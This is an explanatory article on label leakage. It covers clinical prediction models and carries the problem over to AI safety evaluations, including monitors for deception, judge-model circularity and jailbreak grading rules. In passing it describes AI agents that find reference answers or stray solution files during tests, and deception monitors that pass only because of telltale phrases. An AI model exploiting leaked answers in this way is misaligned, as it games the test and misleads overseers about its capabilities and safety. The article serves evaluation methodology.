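# Label Leakage in AI Safety Evaluations

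## What label leakage is and how it distorts a score

Label leakage occurs when the material a machine-learning system sees during a test contains information about the correct answer that the system would not have in the situation the test represents. The system can then score well without the ability or safety property the test is meant to measure. The best-documented cases come from medical prediction models and data-mining competitions. The same fault can arise in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model could do serious harm (in biology or hacking, for example), and in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, such as by being honest.

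The label, or target, is the correct answer for a test item, and evaluators score the system's output against it. The input is everything the system can see or reach while it answers, including files, tools and metadata. Prediction time is when the system must answer. An input is legitimate if it would be available in the same form in real use, which rules out anything recorded after prediction time.

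### An example from medicine

Suppose a clinic wants to know which of its patients will develop high blood pressure within the next year. Each patient is a test item. The label is whether hypertension appears during that year, prediction time is the day of the forecast, and the input is the patient's record up to that day. In 2018 Ye and colleagues published a model for this task, built on statewide electronic health records, and reported an AUROC of 0.870. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.)

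Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) report in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that five of the model's six most important inputs were common drugs for high blood pressure (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan). The model may therefore have been picking out people who already had hypertension but whose records lacked the diagnosis. A physician who sees the prescription can infer this without a model. They invite Ye and colleagues to publish the score without these drugs but do not estimate it themselves, so their letter does not show how much of the 0.870 came from the leak.

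The same letter gives numbers for a second case, predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, once with mechanical ventilation among the inputs and once without. Ventilation usually starts only after admission to intensive care, so including it reveals the outcome. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64. The inflation, meaning the score with the leak minus the score without it, was therefore 0.12. Precision, the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17. A hospital that trusted the first precision figure would expect about half of its alarms to be right, but only about one in six would be.

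### Legitimate for which target, and for what use

The standard definition comes from Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*. They define leakage as the introduction of "information about the data mining target that should not be legitimately ...". This definition depends mainly on the word "legitimately", which they make specific by requiring the modeller to state the model's goal explicitly. Whether an input is legitimate depends on the target and the use.

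Whether a column in a patient record leaks the label depends on the question the model is meant to answer. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of a nerve disorder, rightly kept mechanical ventilation as an input. Its model predicts at hospital discharge how patients will function a year later, and by then it is known who needed a ventilator. The study cautions against reading the result as a forecast from the day of admission.

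For forecasts, Kaufman and colleagues count an input as legitimate only if someone could have observed it before the outcome it is used to predict. They call this condition "no time machine." It excludes ventilation from the intensive-care model. It also excludes the diagnostic codes that hospitals finalize only after a patient has left. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* documents models that wrongly use such codes to predict outcomes of the same hospital stay.

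Meeting this condition may not be enough to prevent leakage. The blood-pressure drugs could be in a patient's record before the forecast, correctly dated, and still spoil the test, because the clinic wanted to find people whose hypertension nobody had yet noticed. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a similar case with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Fever and a racing heart can appear some time before the formal diagnosis, but by then the condition is clinically obvious, so a model that predicts it from those signs is less useful to the doctor. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2024) argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than the time-machine rule. It proposes that modellers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions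 they want, and accepts that some leakage is appropriate.

*Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, gives a rival, causal definition that counts as leakage any input that derives from the target or lies causally downstream of it. This covers most of the clinical cases, but taken literally it is too broad, because symptoms lie downstream of a disease and a diagnostic model can legitimately use them. Whether an input is leakage still depends on how the model will be used, however one draws the causal arrows.

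The other half of the proposal by Kaufman and colleagues is a "learn-predict separation". The modeller first tags each piece of data with the targets it may legitimately help to predict. The modeller then builds each training example using only inputs that are legitimate for its target, which keeps the answer out of the input. The modeller also excludes any example that would be illegitimate for the targets on which the model will later be scored, which keeps the test answers out of the training data.

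### The taxonomy of Kapoor and Narayanan

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) surveys how common such errors are in published science. It collects 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which other researchers had looked for errors in their own discipline, and finds leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers in all. The 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, put the number at 329, and that figure still circulates. A running list on Princeton University's page of the same title had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

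These counts are lower bounds, because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers, not the code. They also include errors other than label leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three classes containing eight types, and only some of these are label leakage as defined above.

| Class | Type | What happens | Label leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | No test set | The modeller scores the model on its own training data | No; this is overfitting |
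| | Joint pre-processing | The modeller fills gaps or resamples before splitting the data | In part: filled-in values can carry the label into the input |
| | Joint feature selection | Test results influence the choice of inputs | No |
| | Duplicates | The same case sits on both sides of the split | No; training contamination is the counterpart in language models |
| Illegitimate inputs | (no subtypes) | An input stands in for the outcome or would be missing in real use | Yes; the central case |
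| Test set from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from after the test period | No |
| | Non-independence | The same patients or units supply training and test cases | No |
| | Sampling bias | The test cases do not represent the population of interest | In part: when the source of a case shows in the input and tracks the label |

Only seven of the 41 reviews on the Princeton list mention illegitimate inputs. One of the seven covers legal prediction, where Medvedeva and colleagues found errors of several types in 156 of 171 papers. The count of seven may understate how common label leakage is, because illegitimate inputs are hard to spot. Readers can see from a paper's methods section that a test set is missing, but an illegitimate input looks like any other column until someone who knows the field asks where it came from.

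Kapoor and Narayanan make much the same point when they decline to subdivide this class, because whether an input is legitimate depends on domain knowledge and the particular problem. Still, the label can get into the input in quite different ways. Sometimes the label is calculated from the inputs. In other cases, a clerk enters a code after the outcome, the people who write the right answers word them differently from the wrong ones, or someone leaves a solution file in a directory that an AI agent can open.

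### Faults that resemble label leakage

Training contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found signs of this when they had language models predict company risks from earnings call transcripts and election winners from candidates' biographies. The models' training data included text written after the events, so a "forecast" could draw on knowledge of what had happened. Cleaning the test input does little to prevent this, because the answer is in the model's weights. Even a model with an early training cutoff can find the answer through a search tool. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on studies in which people talk to models whose knowledge ends at a set date, therefore requires the cutoff to hold for the whole deployed system, not only the base model.

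An overfit model relies on chance patterns that occur only in its training data, so, as Lasko and colleagues put it, it does well on the training data and poorly on test data from the same distribution. Fresh test data will expose overfitting but usually not a leak, because the process that put the label into the training inputs put it into the test inputs too. Ye and colleagues followed good practice by validating their hypertension model on unseen records from the following year, but those records also included the drugs that revealed the label. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) observe in *Model validation in machine learning* that a score from leaky validation may be arithmetically correct but "answer an easier prediction question", and that repeating a faulty procedure only makes the wrong number more stable.

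A badly chosen label is a fault in the stored answer, which measures something other than what the tester cares about, even though the input may be entirely legitimate. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) study this as "label bias", the gap between a proxy label and the true construct of interest. Lasko and colleagues give a well-known example, a 1997 model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would survive given normal hospital care. Its users wanted to know who could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others in the data because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model correctly predicted survival under hospital care, and nothing had leaked, so deleting an input would not have fixed the problem. The users needed a label that measured whether patients could safely go home.

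A low score can also result from a task that is hard given the available evidence, or from a training set that is too small. *Data Leakage*, a guide in the documentation of the data-testing tool DataEval, rightly distinguishes both from leakage, because neither involves information crossing a boundary it should not cross.

### Learning a leak and finding one

Leaks reach a score in two rather different ways, depending on the kind of system under test.

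A classifier fitted to data can use a leak only if it has learned it. The cue must appear in the training examples, coincide with the label often enough for the fitting procedure to pick it up, and recur in the test. In real use the cue is missing, and *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) remarks that the model is then not deployable at all, however good its validation results. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) shows how to test for such a dependence, using judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal and 200 three-word sequences that reveal the outcome. One experiment trains a classifier on these sequences alone to see whether they are sufficient for prediction. Another trains a classifier on the full text and deletes the sequences from the test documents only, to see whether the classifier needs them to predict. A large drop in accuracy in the second experiment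 would indicate reliance, although a classifier can also lose some accuracy because the edited text no longer resembles its training text.

A ready-made language model can exploit a leak without learning anything from the test's own data, and so can an agent, which is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a file system or a browser. The leak only has to exist in the test, and a single item is enough. The model may read a hint in the wording of the question, or the agent may find the reference answer, the stored solution that the grader uses. Whether the leak matters depends on how far the system looks and what it does with what it finds, and both can change from one model to the next while the test stays the same.

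Both settings can occur in one experiment. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, for instance to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The language model is already trained, but the probe is trained for the experiment, so it can learn to rely on a leak just as a clinical model can.

### How much a leak adds

For a test that counts successes, a little arithmetic gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the true success rate, the share of items the system would solve with no leak anywhere. Let f be the share of items that contain a leak, and u the rate at which a leak rescues an item that the system would otherwise fail. The system solves a share p unaided and fails 1 − p. Of the failures, a share f contain a leak, and in a share u of those the leak turns failure into success. Hence

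observed score = p + f × u × (1 − p)

In a test of 1,000 items with p = 0.30, f = 0.32 and u = 0.80, the system solves 300 items by itself and would fail the other 700 without leaks. Leaks are present in 224 of those 700 and let the system answer about 179 of them correctly. The observed score is about 479 out of 1,000, or 0.48, and the inflation is about 0.18. If the evaluators had set an alarm threshold at 0.40, the system would have crossed it only because of the leaks.

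The derivation assumes that leaks are as common among the items the system fails as among those it solves, which may well be false. If every leak fell on an item that the system fails, the same values would give 0.30 + 0.32 × 0.80, or about 0.56. If the leaks fell as far as possible on items it solves anyway, the score would be only about 0.32. The formula also assumes that a leak never makes the system miss an item it would otherwise have got right.

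Because the inflation is proportional to 1 − p, weak systems gain more from the same leak than strong ones. The value of u also depends on the system as much as on the test. Suppose a second system has a higher true rate, p = 0.40, but seldom finds leaked answers, so that u = 0.10. It scores about 0.42 and ranks below the first system, even though it is better at the task, because the first system finds leaked answers more often.

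A detector that relies on a leak can lose all of its measured performance when the leak is absent. Suppose researchers test a deception monitor on 100 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts, and the way they produced the transcripts accidentally left a telltale phrase in 95 of the deceptive ones and 5 of the honest ones. A monitor that has learned to look only for that phrase classifies 190 of the 200 correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.95. In real conversations, where the phrase does not occur, the monitor gives every conversation the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5, which is chance, and it flags none of them. Accuracy can hide this failure, because if one real conversation in a hundred is deceptive, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

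### Which way the error runs

In both examples the leak raises the score. Whether that overstates danger or safety depends on the test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a success is evidence that the model can do something harmful, so a leak will tend to overstate the danger. For example, a model that finds the solution to a hacking exercise in a stray file seems better at hacking than it is. In the test of a detector, a success is evidence that someone would catch the harmful behaviour, so a leak overstates safety. A leak also overstates safety in an alignment evaluation whose wording reveals which answer counts as well behaved.

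The second error is probably worse. People are likely to recheck an alarming capability result, and until the mistake is corrected, the harm is an unnecessary restriction on a model. If a monitor's result is reassuring, people are likely to rely on the monitor and notice the failure only when deception gets past it, if they notice it at all.

The rule about capability tests applies to the level of a score and can fail for changes in it. If f = 0.32 and u = 0.80, as before, and the true success rate doubles from 0.30 in one model to 0.60 in its successor, the observed scores are about 0.48 and 0.70. Both scores overstate what the models can do, but the observed score rises by 0.22 while the true rate rises by 0.30. A developer who watches the test for sudden jumps in capability would therefore see a smaller jump than the one that took place.

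## Labels computed from the inputs

Test builders sometimes calculate the correct answers instead of observing them. They apply a fixed rule to some of the recorded data, then give the same data to the system as input. *Label leakage unmasked*, the audit of autism screening models, writes this as y = g(X_R), where y is the label, g is the rule and X_R is the set of inputs the rule uses. A system that sees X_R can score perfectly by recovering g, without learning anything else about the condition the label names.

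Medicine has many labels of this kind. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, sorts people by cut-offs on a total score. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke-risk score, adds up points for facts in the health record. Some wearable devices label sleep or an irregular heartbeat by fixed thresholds.

### Three rules from intensive care

*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) shows the mechanism on measurements from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. The simplest target in the paper is the liver part of the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. The liver grade depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A level up to 1.2 mg/dl gives a grade of 0, up to 1.9 gives 1, up to 5.9 gives 2, up to 11.9 gives 3, and anything higher gives 4.

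To predict this grade they fitted generalized additive models. Such a model has a separate curve for each input and adds the curves up:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Fit is measured from 0%, no better than always predicting the average, to 100%, an exact reproduction of the labels. With two liver enzymes, a clotting measure and the platelet count as inputs, the fit was 26%. Adding bilirubin raised it to 100%. Plotting the curves shows how the model uses each input, and the curve for bilirubin changed in steps at the thresholds in the definition.

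They repeated the exercise for the kidney part of the score and for Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition of sepsis.

| Target | Rule | Inputs that give the label away | Fit without them | Fit with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Thresholds on one measurement | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | The higher of two threshold scores | Creatinine and 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
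| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection together with an organ score of at least 2 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

The kidney model reaches only 95% because a sum of smooth curves cannot exactly express "the higher of two scores". Suspected infection is only half of the sepsis rule, but it almost determined the label because the patients were very sick. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with suspected infection had an organ score below 2, so about 98% had a positive label. "Suspected infection" also meant that doctors had given a first dose of antibiotics and drawn blood for culture, so the input reflected what the staff already believed. The Epic sepsis model, discussed in the next section, has the same problem.

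Labels like these are standard in the field. Hagmann and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 22 studies on predicting sepsis, 21 of which defined the correct answer by a rule such as Sepsis-3.

### A two-step test for defining inputs

An input that correlates strongly with the label may be part of the rule that computes the label, or it may only be a good predictor. Hagmann and colleagues distinguish these cases with a test that starts from a list of candidate inputs, such as those most correlated with the label.

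In step one, the tester fits additive models to different subsets of the candidates and looks for a nearly perfect fit. If several subsets achieve it, the tester chooses the simplest model. For the liver score, every model that contained bilirubin fitted at 100%, and the simplest used bilirubin alone.

In step two, the tester puts the other inputs back and looks at their curves. If the inputs from step one define the label, the other curves are flat at zero, because the other inputs add no information about the label. The liver enzymes and platelet count contributed to the prediction when bilirubin was left out, but stopped contributing once it was included. If bilirubin had only been a strong predictor, they would still have had some influence.

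The argument for step two is that, with enough data, an additive model converges on the rule that generated the labels and gives a flat curve to every input the rule doesn't use. This holds only if a sum of curves can approximate the rule. The test also finds the rule as it operates in the data, which may differ from the rule as written. In the sepsis model, the organ score had a flat curve even though it is part of the sepsis definition, so an input with a flat curve may still have been used to compute the label.

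The same procedure works on a finished model whose training data and internals are secret. The tester collects the model's predictions on some test inputs and uses them in place of the labels. Hagmann and colleagues applied it to a neural network that predicted the liver score from 43 inputs with 97% accuracy. An additive model reproduced the network's predictions with a fit of 99% when bilirubin was among its inputs and 40% when it was not. With bilirubin included, the curves for the other inputs were again flat.

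They then withheld bilirubin from the trained network by setting it to its average value for every test case. The network predicted 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of test cases whose true score is 0. A second network, trained without bilirubin, also reached 76%. It used the other inputs, but its accuracy was barely better than always predicting 0 would give. The experiment shows that the first network fails when bilirubin is missing, but it does not show whether the network could have learned a good alternative from these data.

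### Forecasts can carry the rule forward

All of these models predict a score from measurements taken at the same moment. Hagmann and colleagues did not test forecasts, but they expect the same problem there, because a patient's bilirubin at one time is similar to the same patient's bilirubin a little later. If a dataset fills gaps by repeating the last known value, the two values are identical. Suppose a laboratory measures 2.5 mg/dl in the morning and nobody repeats the test that day. The dataset copies 2.5 into the evening row, and the rule turns it into an evening score of 2, so a model forecasting that score in the morning already has the number that determines it.

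One remedy is to remove the measurements that produce the label from the input. Another is to keep every input, have the model forecast the later measurements, and apply the labeling rule to the forecast values. The model then has to predict how the patient's bilirubin will change, and the published thresholds are applied to that prediction to get the label. This second remedy still needs real later measurements to check the forecast against, because if the evening value is copied from the morning one, a model can forecast it perfectly by repeating the morning value.

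### The autism questionnaires

*Label leakage unmasked* applies similar reasoning to two public datasets on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. One covers 1,054 toddlers whose parents answered the ten questions of the Q-CHAT-10. The other covers 6,075 children, adolescents and adults with answers to a related questionnaire, the AQ-10. Each of the 7,129 records has a label for autistic traits that is not based on a clinician's diagnosis. For the toddlers, the label is positive in every record with a questionnaire score above 3.

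The audit's framework, CLEAR-RD, compares three sets of inputs. With the score, the ten answers and the demographic data, the models reached an AUROC of 1.000. Without the score, they had to reconstruct it from the answers, and most still reached 0.92 to 0.95. With only age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism, the best model reached 0.766. More complex models did no better on the demographic data, which suggests that the inputs limited performance.

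The audit describes the rule for the older group as approximate. Everyone with a positive label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 1.000, which should have been lower if the score didn't determine over a thousand of the labels. A cut-off of 7 would explain both figures if those 1,076 people all scored exactly 6. The score would then determine the label exactly, as it does for the toddlers.

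Even 0.766 overstates how well demographic data predict the label. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group, so a model could score higher by distinguishing the two datasets. The AUROC was 0.615 within the toddler data alone and 0.733 within the older group.

Removing the answers takes away real evidence about autism along with the leak, so the fall from 1.000 to 0.766 also doesn't measure how far the published results overstate a questionnaire's value. The better fix here is to keep the answers and replace the label with a clinician's diagnosis, which would make the answers legitimate inputs. The audit points to recent work that tested questionnaire-based models in this way.

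Sometimes the labeling rule has been lost, and nobody can tell which inputs it used. In *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring*, Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) trained classifiers to recognize six conditions of steam traps, the valves that drain water from steam pipes. The labels came from rules applied to the sensor readings. Macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and averages over the categories, fell from 0.882 with 108 inputs to 0.500 when a stricter exclusion left 81. Because the original numerical rules are lost, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from removing the leak and how much from losing useful information. Malet and colleagues therefore describe their scores as agreement with the labels, not as detection of verified faults.

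### Keyword rules and judge models

People who evaluate language models seldom have time to read every response, so they use a rule or another model to decide which responses are harmful or evasive. The simplest rules look for common refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses such a rule as its primary measure on about 215,000 responses. A jailbreak succeeds when the model complies with a request it should have refused. The rule counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, does not begin with a block or error message from the provider, and contains none of 30 common refusal phrases. The paper notes that the rule can misjudge a response that includes a refusal phrase but still complies, or a refusal in unusual words. It also reports a judge model's verdicts.

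Using such a rule to grade the model that wrote the responses may be crude, but it is not label leakage. Leakage occurs, as with the liver score, when someone uses the verdicts as labels to test a second system, such as a monitor, that reads the same responses. The words of the response are then X_R, and the monitor can score perfectly by learning the 30 phrases. If a judge model supplies the labels, g is far more complicated, but it is still a function of text that the monitor sees.

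*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the label depends on the choice of g. It examines 10,276 cases in which one of twelve models changed its answer to match a misleading hint, and measures how often the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate was 74.4% using a list of 38 text patterns, 82.6% when a panel of three judge models also checked the cases the list missed, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the combined list and panel, but seventh by Sonnet.

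The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the list and panel counted 1,978 cases as acknowledgements and Sonnet rejected 883 of them. The patterns detect whether the reasoning mentions the hint, whereas Sonnet judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. A monitor trained and tested on the pattern labels could therefore score very well by spotting mentions. This is an inference, since Young did not train such a monitor.

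A judge that helped to make the labels also has an unfair advantage when researchers score it against them. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with judge models, and guards against this by either leaving out a judge's vote on any label it helped to make or dropping that judge from the comparison. Leaving out the vote does not correct errors that several judges share. How good the probes looked still depended on what they were compared with. In a scenario that varied whether a request looked like a test, the probes beat a list of 16 refusal patterns by an average of 0.39 in AUROC, but trailed the best safety judge by 0.01 at predicting unsafe responses. Li and colleagues picked both the best probe and the best judge after seeing the results, so the 0.01 difference does not show which is better.

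A later experiment in the same paper comes close to Hagmann and colleagues' first remedy, which is to keep the labelling separate from the inputs. New probes read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model responds, and judges then label the response. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama 3.1 8B. The separation is incomplete because the judges also see the prompt, so a probe might score well just by recognizing harmful requests. But the AUROC was still 0.973 among harmful requests alone.

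### Judges that are part of the system, or related to it

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, measured what happens when the same judge model helps produce a search system's results and then grades them. They took the systems entered in a 2024 competition and simulated re-sorting each one's results with UMBRELA, a model that grades how relevant a passage is to a query. They then scored the re-sorted results twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with human grades.

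Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that the judge and the humans ranked in opposite order rose from about 8% to 18%. The human grades covered only 27 queries, but a gap of over 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Re-sorting with UMBRELA also improved the systems by human grades, so the judge was useful as a component and failed only as a grader of systems that contained it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends against evaluating a system with a procedure if the system may contain that procedure or a closely related one. Evidence remains thin even in this field. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many papers warn about this circularity but that empirical studies of it are lacking.

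A weaker link between the judge and the training data can also raise a score. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote the training data for the model under test. They fine-tuned copies of a small "student" model, each on 30,000 responses from one teacher: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%.

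With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is common but not universal. It was also weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The 23.6% fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, and to 2.8% when it was from another series in the same family. The effect was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as math questions.

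The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing, but a small classifier told the three students apart with 82% accuracy, so each teacher had left a recognizable style. In a later test with a different judge, rewriting the responses in a neutral style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. On a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, calibrating the judge on held-out examples reduced its bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3.

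In preference leakage, the student model learns the judge's preferences through training, as in training contamination, and the test input contains no leaked information. It is therefore not label leakage in the strict sense. But the effect is similar to that of a leaked rule, because the student has learned part of the function that will grade it.

Judges favour models from their own family even without shared training data of this sort. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge each other's answers in 9,312 comparisons, with no model judging its own. To separate bias from quality, they held the candidate fixed and changed the judge, since a strong family deserves more support from any judge, including its own. Answers from the Qwen family received a support score of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the other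 three, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. The lifts ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7, and adding human verdicts as a control for quality did not shrink the effect.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same tendency for medical answers. Judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher in a list of eight than other judges did, though these included the judge's own answers. Agreement between related models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the same point about judge models in general.

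Safety benchmarks also use labels that models help to make. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) scores seven safety classifiers on Chinese questions and answers against reference labels that four judge models helped to make, and its code release omits those judges and their prompts. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) labels responses by the majority vote of seven judges. It finds that the judges differ systematically and agree little more than expected by chance on attacks that split a harmful request into parts. The majority label therefore depends on which judges are used.

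In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the original judge was one of the three models under evaluation and could see a field describing each item's expected behaviour, which is an answer key in the input. To check this setup, the paper had three models, two of them from outside the evaluated set, judge the same 54 items again, each with and without the field. The judges were also weak on the rarer labels outside the self-grading setup, so circularity alone does not explain the weakness.

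None of these safety studies measures how much a monitor gains when it includes the model that labelled its test, or a closely related one. The retrieval result and the work on related judges make a gain likely, but its size in safety testing is unknown.

### When the rule is the target

Hagmann and colleagues decline to call their case leakage. They argue that a doctor may properly diagnose an illness by its consensus definition, and that the measurements named in the definition are legitimate inputs. In their view, the mistake is using the measurements twice, once as inputs and once to make the label. If bilirubin will be available whenever the network is used, then 97% accurately measures how well the network computes the liver score. But the network isn't useful for this, because anyone with the bilirubin value can look the score up in a table.

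A classifier that reproduces a labeling rule is useful when the rule is expensive to apply. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a company's safety policy is defined by GPT-5-Nano's verdicts when it applies a written rubric to a prompt and response. The verdicts are correct by definition, and a small classifier that matched them could save the company the cost of calling GPT-5-Nano each time, so the overlap between label and input does no harm here. The paper also compares the verdicts with human labels on two public datasets and finds good agreement, with kappas of 0.838 and 0.766 (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect). This comparison is needed to claim that the classifier recognizes what people consider unsafe, but not to claim that it follows the policy.

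The defence fails when the rule is a proxy for something else. Sepsis-3 is a respectable definition, but a hospital buys a warning system to know when to treat. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians vignettes from eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted this onset perfectly from legitimate inputs could still prompt treatment hours too late.

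The same holds for a monitor tested on a judge's labels. Its score measures agreement with that judge. To claim that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, a developer needs at least a sample of labels from people who have examined the behaviour independently.

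## Inputs recorded after the outcome or because of it

A label can reach the input through the timing of a record or the reason for it, even when no rule connects the two. A hospital coder may list a patient's diagnoses after the patient has died. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics hours before the case meets the formal definition. Checking dates can expose the coder's entry, which breaks the "no time machine" condition, but not the antibiotic order, which satisfies it.

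### Diagnostic codes written after discharge

Hospitals summarize each stay in codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan and colleagues tested how well these codes alone could "predict" death in hospital. They trained three common kinds of classifier on earlier admissions and tested them on later ones, leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital, and covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 people. About 2% of the admissions ended in death.

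The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for boosted decision trees and 0.971 for a random forest. Published models with many more kinds of input had scored lower on the same data. The most influential codes explain these high scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113, and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The final list of codes describes how the stay went, but a patient who arrives with stomach pain and dies days later of septic shock has only the stomach pain on record at first.

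Some codes leak the outcome less obviously. A superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th among the inputs to the boosted trees, although it has little to do with death. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record minor conditions when a patient is stable, so the code signals a low risk. Someone who searched the inputs only for words like "death" or "arrest" would have missed this code.

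The experiment has no leak-free comparison, so it does not measure how much leakage inflates the results. Some of the codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions the staff would have known about on the first day.

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, prioritizing those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies on private hospital data are no better, but they have no evidence about those studies.

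A single input field can also leak the outcome. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that forecasts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Its developers excluded ICD codes because MIMIC-IV gives them no timestamp. They then discovered that an earlier version of their model had received the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends and which tends to be longer for patients who die. The new results replace those from the earlier version.

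### What "present on admission" means

Some databases mark each diagnosis code as present on admission or not. The US agency that runs Medicare tells coders to assign this mark after they have assigned the codes, so it records a judgement, made with the whole chart at hand, about what the patient had on arrival. A forecast made at admission can use only what the staff knew at that time, and the mark does not show whether they knew of the condition. If a scan on the fourth day finds a tumour, the tumour was present on admission, but a model running on the first day could not have used it.

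In *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission*, Deschepper, Waegeman and colleagues (2020) relied on the present-on-admission mark for a model built on 34,671 stays at Ghent University Hospital. The AUROC was 0.977 with every code from the stay and 0.948 with only the codes marked as present on admission. It fell to 0.879 when they also removed the 1,063 patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or palliative-care code at admission. Even that last result may depend on information learned after admission, because trained coders at Ghent assign the codes from the patient's records, with the discharge letter as one of their main sources. Deschepper and colleagues see the model as a step towards a bedside tool only if the codes become available in real time.

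*LeakBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build clinical models, also treats the mark as a genuine indicator of what was available at prediction time. It reports an area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is the share of positive cases, of 0.242 with inputs consistent with admission and 0.444 with all the leaky ones added. If the mark lets through some information learned later, the 0.242 is too high and the gap of 0.202 understates the inflation.

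### Storage time

In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe three stages in preparing medical records for a model. Staff and devices enter the data, engineers copy them into simpler tables, and researchers reshape those tables for the model. Errors at any stage can make the data reflect the patient's condition less accurately.

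A value can therefore have several times attached to it. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 9:00 and enters it at 11:30, and the laboratory receives a blood sample at 8:00 and files the result at 10:15. Both measurements have clinical times before 10:00, but neither would have been available to a model running at 10:00.

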